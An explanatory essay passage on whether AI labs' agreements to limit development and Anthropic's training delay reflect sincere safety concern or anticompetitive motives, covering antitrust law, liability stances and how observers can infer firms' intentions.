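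AI labs that privately agree to limit development risk violating American antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and courts are especially severe on agreements to limit output. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The Court held that the danger of competition itself was not a valid defence. A court might likewise reject a safety defence from two labs that agreed to train smaller models.

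Each lab is still allowed to slow down on its own, and firms may generally lobby together for a law that binds them all. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. Firms therefore have a legitimate reason to seek the US government's help, though critics also have reason to scrutinize their requests.

The details of a proposal can help distinguish the two motives. A cartel would want limits that stay low and keep newcomers out, while a safety pact should let the limits rise as safeguards improve and admit anyone who meets the standard. OpenAI proposes linking progress to safeguards, but acknowledges that applying the standards will take judgement, in which established firms might have a say. Audit costs would also burden small firms more unless the rules applied only to the most capable models.

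Amodei's position on liability counts somewhat against the cartel theory. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that firms should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obey the new rules, and that most state laws should be allowed to go further than federal law. A firm that mainly wanted protection would have reason to ask for the opposite.

### Hidden motives and no comparison

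Anthropic may have delayed training because it feared catastrophe, because it wanted to win over a new Congress and new shareholders, or because OpenAI had just lost time, which lowered the risk of falling behind. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post favours a mix of sincere concern and reduced fear of Chinese competition. In game theory terms, a delay driven by fear of catastrophe would be unilateral restraint, while one driven by lower competitive risk would be a conditional strategy.

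A public announcement gives observers only limited evidence of a firm's motives. Suppose a firm that sincerely puts safety first would announce a delay 60% of the time, and a firm that mainly wants good publicity would do so 30% of the time. An observer who thought the two equally likely before the announcement should now put the chance that the firm is sincere at 67%. An action that a publicity-minded firm would hardly ever take would raise that estimate much further.

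It is also impossible to observe how the same labs would have acted in 2026 without rivals. The July break-ins, faster AI research, Coxon's resignation and the approach of two enormous share sales all came within months of one another, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The public record is selective too, since it would not show that a lab had quietly postponed a dangerous project or skipped a test.

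Records kept by embedded evaluators could fill part of this gap, particularly if firms filed their training schedules before deciding to change them. Anthropic's delay may provide a better test. Amodei has said it will last beyond January if the safety work isn't good enough by then. If Anthropic extends the delay while a rival takes the lead, it will be much harder to explain as a small sacrifice that brought good publicity.
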